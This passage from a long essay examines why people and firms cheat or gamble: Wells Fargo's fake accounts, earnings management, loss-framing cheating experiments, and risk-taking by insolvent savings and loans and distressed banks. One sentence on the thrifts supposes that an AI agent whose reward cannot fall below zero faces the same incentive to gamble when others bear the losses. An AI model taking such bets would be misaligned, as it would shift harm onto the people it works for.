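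Senior executives lost a lot of money, but far less than regulators had sought. The board took back or cancelled more than $180 million in pay, including about $69 million from Stumpf and $66 million from Tolstedt. Eight former executives paid the OCC a total of $43.2 million in penalties. Three others fought their cases. Two of them, both former auditors, settled in 2025 for $100,000 and $50,000. American Banker's *OCC settles its last remaining Wells Fargo case for $0* reported that the last case, against the Community Bank's former risk officer, ended with no payment.

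### Why the employees cheated

The Wells Fargo case is poor evidence that an unmet goal is enough to make people lie, although it is often told as a story about targets. Employees who missed their goals could lose a bonus, a promotion, the respect of colleagues and eventually their jobs. To separate the effect of the goals from the effect of these consequences, we would need branches with the same goals and no threat of dismissal, or at least data on how far short of their goals the cheaters were. None of the three documents describes such branches or reports such data.

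The closest thing to a useful comparison is between January and other months. Every year the bank ran a campaign called "Jump into January", with higher daily targets than usual. The directors' consultants found that from 2008 onward, the share of new accounts into which customers put more than a trivial amount of money was always lower in January than in the average month. The branches and employees were largely the same. But the campaign also brought extra rewards and pressure, and bankers held back accounts from December to count them in January, so the difference cannot be attributed to the higher target alone.

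The longer trend is even harder to interpret. Allegations of sales misconduct rose from 288 in the second quarter of 2007 to 1,469 in the last quarter of 2013, nearly tripling per employee. The directors attribute this to increasingly difficult goals, but the peak came just after the first newspaper article, when more people would have known what to report. The share of new accounts with money in them, which depends less on publicity, fell from about 90 percent in 2005 to below 80 percent in 2012, then recovered to more than 95 percent by 2016. The bank was easing its goals and tightening its controls during the recovery, so either could have caused it.

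Pay seems to have mattered less than fear. Shearman & Sterling read 1,341 files on employees who had left after investigations, and found that the employees often mentioned sales pressure but rarely their bonuses. The files were not a random sample, and someone under investigation would rather admit to fear than to greed. One senior executive who read 19 complaints in 2016 thought that at least half involved both motives. But the bonuses were only around two dollars a sale, which gave employees little reason to forge a signature.

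Risk-seeking for losses adds little to an explanation of the cheating, because cheating was probably safer than missing a sales goal. The head of corporate investigations testified that a manager was almost certain to notice a missed goal, whereas an employee who occasionally opened a fake account had a very small chance of being caught. Over roughly the same years, the bank dismissed about 8,500 people for weak sales and 5,300 for cheating. Those totals do not give the odds for any one person, and forging bank records is a crime, so getting caught could be worse than an ordinary dismissal. Still, an employee who expected to be fired for missing the goal could prefer a small risk of being fired for fraud without being risk-seeking.

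Limited liability fits the case better, at least in part. Someone who is about to lose a job anyway has less to fear from being dismissed for cheating, and customers bore some of the harm, in fees and damaged credit ratings. Following the investigator's 2004 advice to stop threatening employees' jobs would have given them something to lose again. But limited liability doesn't explain everyone who cheated. Many were presumably in no immediate danger of losing their jobs, and some cheated to help others. One branch manager said he often ordered unauthorized debit cards to help his bankers reach their targets.

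Employees also learned from one another, unlike the students, who each checked their answers alone. Those who moved between branches brought the methods with them, and junior staff often said that a branch manager had told them what to do. Very few files describe explicit orders from higher up, and nine of the 1,341 accuse a district manager of directing misconduct. A new banker who saw colleagues praised for opening fake accounts may have thought this was part of the job. The thousands of offenders therefore did not all decide independently, and a few aggressive managers in Los Angeles or Arizona may have greatly influenced the totals.

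### Misconduct among successful firms

Executives at Wells Fargo also had a target, because investors had come to expect the number of products per household to rise. The number rose by 0.11 in 2013, and the bank announced a record. According to facts the bank later admitted, 0.04 of the increase came from adding a new type of product to the count without telling investors, and the rest came from products that nobody had used for at least a year.

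Degeorge, Patel and Zeckhauser (1999), in *Earnings Management to Exceed Thresholds*, looked for similar behaviour in the quarterly results of 5,387 American companies from 1974 to 1996. Small losses were less common than small profits, although the two should be about equally common if executives simply reported what their companies earned. Results also clustered just above two other thresholds, the company's earnings in the same quarter of the previous year and stock analysts' forecasts, but the effect was strongest at zero. Companies that had barely cleared a threshold later did worse than comparable ones, as one would expect if they had borrowed from future earnings.

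The study measures how sharply the distribution breaks at each threshold, but not what share of companies manipulated their results. Using annual data, Burgstahler and Dichev (1997) estimated that 30 to 44 percent of companies that would have reported a small loss manipulated their earnings to report a profit, and that 8 to 12 percent of those facing a small decline in earnings did so to report an increase.

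These figures look like the lies of students who were one word short, on a much larger scale, but an executive can often lift earnings over a threshold legally, for example by postponing an advertising campaign until the next quarter. Durtschi and Easton (2005) showed that the way researchers select companies and adjust for their size can also produce such breaks in the distribution of earnings, so its shape alone does not prove manipulation.

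In *Incentives to Cheat*, Harris and Bromiley (2007) studied clearer cases of misconduct. They used a list from the research arm of Congress of companies that had to correct their accounts because of irregularities between 1997 and 2002, and compared these with similar companies that did not. Companies that performed worse than others in their industry were more likely to have misstated their accounts. So were companies that paid their chief executives largely in stock options, which makes it hard to attribute the misstatements to failure alone.

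Mishina, Dykes and colleagues (2010) found nearly the opposite in *Why "Good" Firms Do Bad Things*. Large American manufacturers in the 1990s were more likely to engage in illegal activity when they performed better than their own aspirations or investors' expectations. The researchers suggest that success makes managers overconfident and raises the standard the company must meet next time.

The two results can both be true, because falsified financial accounts are mainly useful to a company with something to hide, while price fixing, for instance, can raise profits for a company at any level of performance. Both studies also count only the companies that were caught. Some of the successful companies may have done well because they broke the law. Measuring performance a year earlier doesn't rule this out, since corporate misconduct can go on for a decade or more.

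If failure were the only cause of misconduct, companies that were beating expectations should have been the least likely to offend. They may well have feared failing the next year, when investors would expect even more. But this explanation changes the reference point after the fact, from the target a company has just beaten to one it might miss later, and almost any company has such a target.

Wells Fargo would be hard to classify as a success or a failure. Its Community Bank brought in more than half of the company's profits between 2010 and 2016, and other bankers admired its cross-selling record. A researcher who compared it with its competitors would have counted it as a success, even though many of its branch employees missed their quotas every quarter.

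## Cheating when pay is described as a loss

Wells Fargo's employees could lose their jobs, which is a real loss however anyone describes it. Loss framing changes only how an employer describes pay. If the description alone made people cheat more, companies could reduce cheating at no cost by rewording their bonus letters.

The anagram experiment contained some loss framing because the paid students received their money in advance, and this may explain some of their false claims. Two later experiments tested the effect of framing directly and led to opposite conclusions.

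### Thirty euros in an envelope

Grolleau, Kocher and Sutan (2014), in *Cheating and Loss Aversion*, gave 259 students in Dijon, France, five minutes to work on 20 number puzzles. Each puzzle had two grids of nine decimal numbers, and the student had to find one number in each grid so that the two added up to exactly 10. A solved puzzle was worth €1.50. Students in the gain version received their pay at the end, while those in the loss version received an envelope with €30 in cash at the start and gave back €1.50 for every puzzle they had not solved.

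The experimenter checked the work of some students in each version. The others counted their own correct answers, shredded their worksheets and reported a score that nobody could verify.

When the experimenter checked the work, framing made no difference: students solved 3.93 puzzles on average in the gain version and 4.00 in the loss version. Students who reported their own scores claimed an average of 5.42 in the gain version and 9.56 in the loss version. Compared with the students whose work was checked, they overstated their results by about 1.5 puzzles in the gain version and 5.6 in the loss version. Few lied as much as they could have, and only about 7 percent of the self-reporting students in the loss version claimed all 20 puzzles.

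The framing effect came mostly from men, whose claims rose from 5.50 to 11.94. Women's claims rose from 5.24 to 6.87, an increase that could easily be due to chance. Grolleau and colleagues had no convincing explanation for the difference between men and women. Earlier research suggested that women are, if anything, more loss-averse than men, so the framing should have affected them more. The 2016 journal version of *Cheating and Loss Aversion* had 600 participants and came to the same conclusion about framing.

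### Two reasons to expect an effect

Loss aversion predicts this result because it makes each false claim more valuable. Suppose a student has solved four puzzles and considers claiming a fifth. In the gain version, the lie raises her pay from €6 to €7.50. In the loss version, it reduces her loss from €24 to €22.50. Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimates put the lie's value to her at 1.05 in the gain version and 2.04 in the loss version, so it can outweigh about twice as much guilt in the loss version. Without the loss-aversion multiplier, its value in the loss version would be only 0.90, and she would be slightly less tempted than in the gain version.

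Risk-seeking for losses also predicts more lying in the loss version, where honesty means a sure loss, but only if lying is risky. The shredder was meant to convince students that nobody could catch them, and Grolleau and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment formally involved no risk. Some students may still have worried a little about being caught, but prospect theory predicts that people are extra cautious when they face a small chance of a larger loss.

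### Seven studies that found no difference

Zeif and Yechiam (2025), in *The effect of gain and loss framing on cheating*, ran seven studies with 3,803 American online workers in total. They measured the effect of framing with Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual results. Across the seven studies, *d* was 0.004 (95 percent confidence interval −0.061 to 0.069). For the students in Dijon who reported their own scores, the published averages and spreads give a *d* of about 0.75.

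One of the seven was a preregistered study modelled closely on the French experiment. The workers had two minutes to answer up to 15 short logic questions, many with an obvious but wrong answer. They knew from the start whether they would gain 50 cents for each correct answer or lose 50 cents for each one they missed. Half typed their answers, which the researchers marked. The other half wrote on paper, saw the solutions and reported how many they had got right.

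| | Grolleau and colleagues, 2014 version | Zeif and Yechiam, replication |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 259 students in France | 800 online workers in the United States |
| Most they could gain or lose | €30, in cash for the loss group | $7.50, on screen |
| Checked score, gain version | 3.93 of 20 | 1.90 of 15 (both versions together) |
| Checked score, loss version | 4.00 of 20 | |
| Self-reported score, gain version | 5.42 of 20 | 6.05 of 15 |
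| Self-reported score, loss version | 9.56 of 20 | 5.98 of 15 |

The online workers cheated a great deal. They claimed about 6.0 correct answers on average, while those whose answers the researchers marked averaged only 1.9. They therefore overstated their results by 27 percent of the maximum score of 15, almost the same as in the French loss version (28 percent) and far more than in the French gain version (7 percent). A lack of cheating cannot explain why framing had no effect. The workers could also have cheated more, since the average claim was well below the maximum.

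The replication is also precise enough to rule out an effect close to the French result. Given the published standard errors, loss framing could plausibly have raised the average claim by about 0.8 answers at most, compared with 4.1 puzzles in Dijon. However, among workers whose answers the researchers marked, those in the loss version got 24 percent of their attempted questions right, against 31 percent in the gain version. Workers in the loss version could therefore have exaggerated slightly more while making equal claims, but the statistical test for this found no evidence of it.

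### Looking up the answer

A worker can report too high a score without lying, for example by marking a doubtful answer generously. Zeif and Yechiam therefore ran another study in which cheating meant breaking a rule. They told 400 workers not to use online resources, then asked them for the average life expectancy in Africa in 2024. Few people know the answer, but a search engine displayed it as 64.38 years. The researchers counted that figure, its rounded forms and one other prominent search result as signs of cheating.

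By this measure, 16.0 percent cheated in the gain version and 16.5 percent in the loss version, though a few of them may have guessed 64. The instructions did affect the rate. An explicit ban on online resources and on leaving the experiment's window reduced it to 9.7 percent, from 23.2 percent among workers who had received a vaguer request. Only ten cents depended on the answer, so the study is better evidence about small temptations than about large ones.

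### Reports of random numbers

In three of the other studies, workers had a calculator program generate four random numbers between 0 and 1. The average of honest reports should be close to 0.5, so the researchers could detect cheating in a group without identifying individual liars. In the first two, workers reported the numbers themselves, and higher numbers raised their pay in the gain version but lowered it in the loss version. Workers cheated slightly in both versions. Framing made no difference in the first study, and in the second, workers cheated more in the gain version, if anything (*d* = 0.18, *p* = 0.07).

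In the first study, somewhat fewer workers in the loss version reported numbers that favored them, but those who did exaggerated more. These opposite effects can offset each other in an average. They would fit a theory that losses deter some people from small lies but lead others to tell big ones. The second study again found fewer favorable reports in the loss version, but no difference in how much people exaggerated. Some workers may have found it confusing that low numbers paid more.

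The third study removed that source of confusion. Workers reported only whether their average was above 0.5, and "above" was worth a dollar in both versions. In the gain version 58.7 percent reported "above", and in the loss version 63.2 percent did. A preregistered study repeated this task with 800 workers and varied the amount at stake. With 20 cents at stake, the figures were 60.4 percent in the gain version and 64.5 percent in the loss version, and with five dollars they were 62.2 and 66.3 percent.

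Making the prize 25 times larger left the gap between the versions at about four percentage points. None of the three gaps is statistically significant, but all point toward more cheating under loss framing. The pooled figures are roughly 65 percent under loss framing and 60 percent without it, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in eight. This is the best hint in the seven studies of a framing effect, and it suggests a small one.

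### What is left of the two predictions

The null result counts against the claim that loss framing makes people cheat because they are loss averse. Either the workers never came to regard the initial balance as their own, so giving some of it up did not feel like a loss, or they did not mind small losses much more than they enjoyed small gains.

Zeif and Yechiam found some support for the second possibility. After one of the random-number tasks, they offered each worker an even chance of winning or losing the amount the worker had just reported. Someone with a loss-aversion coefficient of 2 should refuse such a bet, but 80 percent of the workers accepted it. Those who refused had cheated slightly more, in both versions. However, anyone who had inflated the reported amount faced a larger bet and had more reason to refuse it, so the result does not show that loss aversion made them cheat.

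The studies largely did not test risk-seeking for losses. They never offered workers a choice between a sure loss and an even chance of a bigger one, the case in which prospect theory most clearly predicts gambling. Workers could lie with little or no fear of being caught, so a person who would gamble recklessly to escape a loss might still behave the same way in the gain and loss versions of these tasks.

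### Rooms and neighbours

Both results could be correct if something other than the wording caused the difference in Dijon. Zeif and Yechiam point out that the French researchers assigned whole rooms to one version or the other, so anything unusual about a room affected everyone in it. The French researchers also recorded where people sat, and among the self-reporting students in the loss version, each student's score had a correlation of 0.53 with the average score of the two neighbours.

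Students may have noticed that their neighbours were keeping most of the money and done the same. But the correlation was also 0.40 in the gain group whose work the experimenter checked, where nobody could inflate a score. Friends of similar ability may have sat together, or students may have copied from each other. Twenty students in a room who influence or resemble one another provide less evidence than 20 independent ones, so the usual statistical tests, which assume independence, overstate how certain the result is.

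The two versions differed in procedure as well as wording. The self-reporting students in the loss version had the cash in front of them and decided how much to hand back, whereas those in the gain version had to report a score before receiving any money. People may find it easier to keep money than to ask for it, even if they have no special dislike of losses.

### Cash on the table

In *Measure for measure*, Cannito, Palumbo and Sacco (2023) tried to separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the cash. They gave 244 students the same kind of number puzzles, with either €2 or €20 at stake. Half of the students saw the money in a box before they began, and the other half only heard about it. The researchers could compare each student's real score with the claimed one because they had modified the shredder to leave the worksheets intact, and each worksheet carried a hidden identifying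 number. On average, students solved 3.76 puzzles and claimed 4.77.

Framing had no overall effect (*p* = 0.994), but it had opposite effects in two of the four situations. Loss framing raised cheating by about 1.9 puzzles when students had seen the €20, and gain framing raised it by about the same amount when they had only heard about the €2. Framing made no clear difference in the other two situations.

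This is the best defence of the French result, because the students in Dijon also had a substantial sum of cash in front of them and the American online workers did not. It would also apply to the paid students in the anagram experiment, who had 14 dollar bills. But Cannito and colleagues had only about 30 students in each of their eight conditions, and groups that small can differ widely by chance. The reversal for small sums is also hard to explain with ordinary loss aversion, which would have to disappear and then change direction. Another laboratory should repeat the €20 condition with several hundred people before anyone relies on the result.

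The size of the stakes alone is a weaker defence, because people do not simply cheat more as the reward grows, although the seven American studies used five dollars and cannot show what would happen with 500. In *Experimental evidence of the effect of financial incentives and detection on dishonesty*, participants reported how many of ten impossible puzzles they had solved. Those who earned more per puzzle made fewer false claims, perhaps because a larger theft is harder to reconcile with thinking of oneself as honest. A larger loss could also reduce cheating for this reason.

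### Earned money and harder tasks

People may not mind losing money they did not earn. Zeif and Yechiam acknowledge this limitation in their studies and note that most other experiments that found no framing effect also used unearned money. But this cannot explain why their result differs from the French one, since the students in Dijon had not earned their €30 either. In *Cognitive load promotes honesty*, Reis, Pfister and Foerster (2022) let participants lose money they had worked for, and the prospect of a loss still did not increase lying. When participants had little else to think about, they lied more for gains than to avoid losses.

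The type of task might also matter. Losses seem to make people pay more attention and try harder, and people trying hard to do well may be more tempted to cheat. If so, framing should affect cheating on puzzles but not on dice rolls, where effort is useless. Earlier studies roughly followed this pattern. But the American workers inflated their claims about logic questions equally in both versions, and framing has sometimes mattered in tasks that require no effort. In *Replication*, Huynh (2020) had Vietnamese students report coin flips and found that a financial incentive increased cheating only when the students felt they were facing a loss.

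Leisge, Welsch and colleagues (2025), in *Framing effects and social context as determinants of dishonest behavior*, used a task in which honest mistakes were less likely than in arithmetic. They showed 238 people in Germany 80 pairs of pictures and asked whether they could find at least one difference in each pair. Half of the pairs were identical, so a "yes" to one of those was false. For 40 pairs, the pay was described as earning 3 cents for every "yes", and for the other 40, as starting with €1.20 and losing 3 cents for every "no".

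Participants made an average of 2.86 false claims out of a possible 20 in the gain half, and 0.40 more in the loss half. The confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.01 to 0.82, and the *p*-value was 0.058, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Leisge and colleagues calculated a Bayes factor of 0.43, which they describe as moderate evidence that framing has no effect. That description is generous, because the data were only about 2.3 times as likely without an effect as with one.

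Their result is close to the American one. A difference of 0.40 false claims corresponds to a *d* of roughly 0.08, just above the upper end of the interval from the seven studies. Loss framing may therefore increase cheating very slightly, but too little to matter to most employers. Asking each person to work under both descriptions may also have weakened the effect, since people who noticed the change could have tried to behave consistently. The setting made more difference than the framing. Participants cheated more online than in the laboratory, although the researchers had recruited the two groups differently. Nothing suggested that the online setting hid an effect of framing, which makes it less likely that the American studies missed one for that reason.

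Zeif and Yechiam suspect that journals more readily published studies that seemed to confirm loss aversion because the idea had become so popular. They do not test this, and their average of 0.004 comes from one research team using one recruitment website. Only two of the seven studies were preregistered. Still, the French effect was so large that it should have been easy to replicate. If it depends on visible cash, or on what people in the same room are doing, it is not mainly an effect of describing pay as a loss.

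### When the loss is real

Participants in these experiments risked little more than money they had just been given or had earned during the session, and most could not have gone home poorer than they came, whatever they reported. The null results are therefore weak evidence of how someone would behave who might lose savings, a home or a career, or how a trader would behave who has already lost real money.

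Several studies have asked people to imagine larger losses, in scenarios about tax returns, bribes and insider information. The prospect of a loss made people more willing to act unethically. But the sums were usually very large, as Zeif and Yechiam observe, so people may have been reacting to the threat of ruin, which someone can fear without giving every loss more weight than an equal gain.

Real losses also change people's circumstances, which makes the cause of any cheating harder to identify. Grolleau and colleagues suggested that welfare offices with few inspectors should monitor people who might lose a benefit they already receive more closely than people applying for one. This advice could be right even if framing has no effect. A woman who has received 500 euros a month for two years may have signed a lease she cannot afford without the money, while an applicant has not yet made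 such a commitment. If inspectors found more fraud among existing recipients, the need to pay rent could explain it as well as loss aversion could, and describing the benefit as a gain would not remove that need.

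## Insolvent savings and loans in the 1980s

The American savings and loan crisis is the best-known example of gambling for resurrection. Savings and loan associations, or thrifts, took deposits and lent the money to home buyers. By the end of 1982, hundreds of them owed depositors more than their assets were worth, but the government let them stay in business. The owners had no investment left to lose, and a federal insurance fund would cover any further losses.

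### How the thrifts became insolvent

A typical thrift made 30-year fixed-rate mortgages and financed them with deposits that savers could soon withdraw. When interest rates rose sharply in the late 1970s, the thrift had to pay savers more but earned no more on its old mortgages. The FDIC's *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking* gives the example of a $100,000 mortgage that pays 8 percent. Once the market rate has risen to about 10 percent, an investor could earn the same $8,000 a year by lending about $80,000 at the new rate. The mortgage is therefore worth only about $80,000, but the thrift still owes its depositors $100,000.

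Thrifts lost $8.7 billion in 1981 and 1982. Their tangible capital, which is total assets minus debts and intangible assets, fell from 5.3 percent of assets in 1980 to 0.5 percent in 1982. By this measure 415 thrifts were insolvent at the end of 1982, and they held about a third of the industry's assets.

Regulators left insolvent thrifts open mainly because they could not afford to close them. A national commission later estimated that closing them in early 1983 would have cost about $25 billion, but the Federal Savings and Loan Insurance Corporation, which insured thrift deposits, had $6.3 billion. The Reagan administration opposed spending cash on the problem and did not want to alarm the public with a wave of closures. Many officials also thought the thrifts were insolvent only on paper and would recover when interest rates fell.

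The regulators therefore loosened the rules so that insolvent thrifts could comply. They lowered the capital requirement from 5 percent of insured deposits to 3 percent. They also allowed generous accounting. A healthy thrift that took over the lender in the example, paying nothing for it, could record the missing $20,000 as an asset called goodwill and write it off over as long as 40 years. By the end of 1983, goodwill made up two-thirds of the industry's capital under the regulators' accounting rules.

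This was a gamble by the regulators too, and it partly succeeded. Interest rates fell, and many traditional thrifts were profitable again in 1983. But thrifts without any tangible capital still controlled 35 percent of the industry's assets, and they now had far more freedom to take risks. Congress had raised the deposit insurance limit from $40,000 to $100,000 per account, started to phase out the ceilings on deposit rates and allowed thrifts to lend developers the full appraised value of a project. The industry grew by 56 percent between 1982 and 1985, more than twice as fast as commercial banks. Some thrifts bought casinos, ski resorts and windmill farms, but the FDIC attributes most of the damage to loans to property developers. Cleaning up the industry eventually cost about $160 billion.

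### A bad bet that pays the owners

Suppose a thrift has assets worth 95 and owes 100 to insured depositors. If its owners hold safe assets until regulators close it, they get nothing and the insurer pays the missing 5. The owners could instead put everything into a property development with a 20 percent chance of raising the assets to 130 and an 80 percent chance of reducing them to 70.

| | Value of assets | Owners receive | Insurer pays |
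|---|---|---|---|
| Safe assets | 95 | 0 | 5 |
| Bet succeeds (20%) | 130 | 30 | 0 |
| Bet fails (80%) | 70 | 0 | 30 |
| Average result of the bet | 82 | 6 | 24 |

The bet lowers the expected value of the assets from 95 to 82, a loss of 13. But it is worth 6 to the owners, because they keep everything above 100 if it succeeds and pay nothing if it fails. The insurer's expected cost rises by 19, the sum of the owners' gain and the loss in asset value.

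The same reasoning can be written for any assets *A* and deposits *D*. The owners receive whichever is larger, *A − D* or zero, and the insurer pays whichever is larger, *D − A* or zero. The difference between these two amounts is always *A − D*, so on average

$$E[\text{owners receive}] = E[A] - D + E[\text{insurer pays}]$$

A bet can therefore reduce the average value of the assets and still benefit the owners, if it increases the insurer's expected cost by more than it reduces that value.

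A risk-neutral owner, who cares only about the average payoff, prefers an average of 6 from the bet to 0 from the safe assets. Even a very cautious owner should accept the bet, because it never leaves the owner with less than the safe assets would. Loss aversion is also irrelevant, because no outcome is a loss compared with what the owner would get from the safe assets.

Without limited liability, risk-seeking for losses would not make this bet attractive. If the owners had to make up any shortfall themselves, they would be choosing between a certain loss of 5 and a bet that loses 18 on average. Under Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 value function, the certain loss is worth about −9 and the bet about −32. Adjusting for how people misjudge probabilities raises the bet's value only to about −25, so a typical participant in their experiments would turn it down.

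Owners with enough capital of their own would also turn the bet down. With assets of 130, the same bet, which gains 35 or loses 25, would leave them with 65 or 5 after paying depositors, an average of 17, compared with 30 if they did nothing. Owners with less than 25 of capital, however, would not bear the whole loss. If their capital is *e*, the bet is worth 0.2 × (*e* + 35) to them, which is more than *e* whenever *e* is below 8.75. Owners can therefore be tempted before they are insolvent, but the temptation is weaker then. At a capital of 5, the bet gains them 3 on average, half of what it gains them at −5.

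An ordinary lender would charge a failing company more or refuse to lend to it. But the thrift insurer charged every thrift the same rate regardless of risk, and insured depositors had little reason to care what a thrift did with their money. An insolvent thrift could therefore attract more deposits by offering slightly higher interest, and use them to make a bigger bet. The same incentive to gamble exists wherever someone else bears the losses beyond a certain point, as with a trader who has hidden losses or an AI agent whose reward cannot fall below zero.

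### Which thrifts recovered

In *Troubled Savings and Loan Institutions*, DeGennaro, Lang and Thomson (1991) took the 300 largest thrifts whose capital was less than 5 percent of their assets at the end of 1979 and followed them through the 1980s. Only 39, or 13 percent, recovered, which meant still being in business ten years later and having rebuilt their capital to at least 5 percent. Regulators closed 25 percent, another 30 percent merged with other institutions, and the remaining 32 percent were still open with too little capital.

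The researchers could not tell from the 1979 accounts which thrifts would recover. Differences appeared in the first half of the 1980s. Until June 1985, the thrifts that never recovered grew by 37.4 percent a year, compared with 28.3 percent for those that did. The thrifts that never recovered also put more money into land, commercial property and junk bonds, and relied more on brokered deposits, which middlemen collect from investors looking for the highest rate. Their riskier assets did not earn them significantly more income. After regulators restricted growth and risky investments in 1985, the thrifts that never recovered grew by 4.0 percent a year, compared with 7.6 percent for those that did.

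DeGennaro and colleagues also considered whether all these thrifts had made similar bets and the 39 survivors had been lucky. If so, the survivors' assets in the mid-1980s should have been as risky as the other thrifts' assets, but they were safer. Few thrifts seem to have saved themselves by winning a large bet.

It is harder to say whether the others were gambling deliberately. A manager who honestly misjudged the Texas property market would have produced the same fast growth and bad loans, and DeGennaro and colleagues accept that bad judgement or bad luck may explain many failures. The surviving thrifts grew by 28 percent a year, so they were not especially cautious either. They also received much more new capital from investors. That money gave owners something to lose, which could have made them more careful, but investors may also have chosen thrifts that were already careful.

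The owners' incentives changed in 1989, which provides a better test. The insurer had often kept failed thrifts going with financial assistance. In February, President George H. W. Bush proposed abolishing the insurer, and in August Congress created a new agency that would only sell or close failed thrifts. Sharma and Banerjee (2019), in *Risk-Shifting, Regulation, and Government Assistance*, found that thrifts with a high risk of failure then moved into securities relative to thrifts with a low risk. Securities were safer and easier to sell than most loans.

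Sharma and Banerjee also compared stock thrifts, which belong to shareholders, with mutual thrifts, which belong to their depositors. Shareholders have more to gain from a gamble, because they can pass the losses on to depositors or the insurer. After the change, stock thrifts shifted toward securities relative to mutual thrifts. They estimate that the 207 stock thrifts in their sample held $4.5 billion more in securities, and had made $2.14 billion less in high-risk loans, than they would have under the old system.

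This suggests that shareholders had taken extra risks while they could count on government help. An earlier study, Esty (1997), also found that stock thrifts took more risks than mutual ones between 1982 and 1988. But the 1989 law also raised capital requirements, banned junk bonds and limited commercial property loans, so some thrifts may have bought securities just to comply. Two of Sharma and Banerjee's other results fit the gambling explanation poorly. Stock thrifts increased their construction and land loans relative to mutual thrifts, although these were among the riskiest loans they could make. And the thrifts that moved most strongly into securities had little capital but were large and profitable, so they were hardly close to failing.

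### Banks that cut their risks

The strongest evidence against gambling for resurrection comes from commercial banks. In *Do Distressed Banks Really Gamble for Resurrection?*, Ben-David, Palvia and Stulz (2019) examined quarterly reports from nearly all American commercial banks in 1985–1994 and 2005–2014, two periods with waves of bank failures. They called a bank distressed if it was in the lowest tenth on two measures, its capital as a share of assets and its Z-score. The Z-score is a bank's average return plus its capital ratio, divided by the volatility of its returns. It shows roughly how far returns would have to fall, relative to their usual variation, to wipe out the bank's capital.

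These banks were 18 to 19 percentage points more likely than other banks to fail within three years. Only about 2 percent of all banks failed in that time. If the theory described the typical distressed bank, they should have raised deposit rates, grown quickly and bought riskier assets.

On average they did the opposite. In the earlier period, in the year after a bank became distressed, its assets shrank by 8.2 percent, its loans by 8.7 percent and its deposits by 9.2 percent, relative to other banks at the time. It offered slightly lower deposit rates, cut its dividends by about a quarter and raised some new capital. Its capital ratio rose by about 0.8 percentage points, and its earnings became less volatile. The results for 2005–2014 were similar, although distressed banks rebuilt their capital about half as fast during the financial crisis.

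Banks that failed within the year dropped out of the data, which could have made distressed banks look more prudent than they were. Ben-David and colleagues checked this by measuring changes over a single quarter, when fewer banks had time to fail, and found that capital ratios rose at about the same pace. They conclude that some banks probably gambled, but that the theory does not help explain the behavior of the average distressed bank.

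### Why the results differ

Part of the answer is that most of these banks still had capital to lose. In the earlier period, 99 percent of all quarterly reports showed capital above 3.3 percent of assets. About 4 percent of the reports came from distressed banks, so at least three-quarters of those were also above that level. Hundreds of thrifts, by contrast, had no tangible capital. A bank with 5 in capital gains less from the example bet than an insolvent thrift does, and modest costs could cancel the gain. However, reported capital can be overstated, and some of the distressed banks may actually have been insolvent.

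An average can also hide gambling by a few banks. If 95 distressed banks shrink by 10 percent and five double in size, the average still falls by 4.5 percent, but those five may cause most of the insurer's losses. Studies of other banks also do not all agree with Ben-David and colleagues. Hovakimian and Kane (2000), in *Effectiveness of Capital Regulation at U.S. Commercial Banks, 1985 to 1994*, concluded from stock prices that large American banks had shifted risk onto the government in the same years, despite the capital rules. According to Ben-David and colleagues' own review, Icelandic banks refinanced loans to their owners and other big borrowers after the markets turned in 2007, which looks like gambling. In Italy, about a third of the banks whose profits had plunged later recovered, and these were the ones that cut lending to their riskiest borrowers.

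*Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) studied more than 5,000 failures of American banks between 1863 and 2024, excluding thrifts. In their last decade, failing banks typically grew rapidly and then shrank, and the losses often followed the growth. Many of the fatal loans therefore date from when the bank still looked healthy. Such a bank could cost the insurer a great deal and still appear careful in Ben-David and colleagues' data, which track a bank only after it is in trouble. If so, the threat of failure cannot explain its recklessness.

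Correia and colleagues also found that banks increasingly relied on expensive funding, such as time deposits and wholesale loans, as they approached failure. They may have been funding new bets, but a bank that is losing money also needs to replace cash and may have no cheaper source. The thrifts' growth in the early 1980s is easier to interpret because they were expanding while they took in new money.

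#### Supervision

Bank supervisors were also better equipped than thrift supervisors to stop a gamble. In 1984 the average thrift examiner earned $24,775, while an examiner at the Federal Reserve earned $37,900. Thrifts often hired away the experienced examiners who supervised them. Thrift examiners mostly checked whether institutions followed the rules, not whether their loans were sound. In the district that covered Texas, examinations fell by a third after the regional office moved from Little Rock to Dallas in 1983.

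Correia, Luck and Verner (2026), in *Supervising Failing Banks*, estimated the effects of strict supervision. Some American banks alternate between federal examiners and state examiners, who are more lenient. When the 2008 crisis began, which of the two was due to examine a bank next was close to random. Among 116 banks that failed, stricter supervision brought closure forward by about 432 days. It also reduced the insurer's loss, which averaged 22 cents per dollar of the bank's assets, by about 9 cents, though this estimate is imprecise. Losses may have been smaller because banks gambled less, because strict examiners forced them to keep more honest accounts, or because those examiners closed some banks that were in better shape. But banks under stricter supervision also lent about 6 percent less.

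However, supervision can't fully explain why distressed banks cut their risks. In 1991, Congress required regulators to intervene as a bank's capital fell, but distressed banks cut their risks to a similar degree before and after that law. In the later period, Ben-David and colleagues still found these cuts when they excluded the banks subject to the law's restrictions.

#### Managers and the value of staying open

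The person who decides whether to gamble may not be the one who would profit. In a bank with thousands of shareholders, a salaried manager who wins a desperate bet keeps the job, but most of the money goes to the shareholders. If the bet fails, the manager may never work in banking again. At many thrifts, the owner was also the manager. Until 1982 a federally chartered stock thrift needed at least 400 shareholders, and nobody could own more than 10 percent of it. Regulators then dropped these limits, so property developers and other newcomers could buy or start a thrift and run it themselves.

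Owners also have a reason to be careful if the business is valuable as long as it stays open. A bank may have loyal customers and access to cheap deposits, and economists call the value of these advantages its franchise value. Suppose the thrift with assets of 95 also has a franchise worth 10, and regulators will leave it open if it plays safe. If it holds safe assets, the owners keep the 10 for certain. The bet gives them a 20 percent chance of 30 plus the franchise, which is worth 8 on average, so they should refuse it even though the thrift is insolvent on paper. They should accept it if the franchise is worth less than 7.5.

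Franchise value, such as loyal customers, could explain why an established commercial bank would shrink and wait for better times while a new thrift in Texas would not. Regulators granted almost 500 new thrift charters between 1980 and 1986, and those thrifts had few loyal customers to lose. Sharma and Banerjee describe an earlier study that fits this explanation. It found that thrifts with low franchise value took greater risks between 1986 and 1988. Ben-David and colleagues mention a similar pressure on banks, whose customers and business partners may leave if they see the bank gambling.

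### Taking the money without a bet

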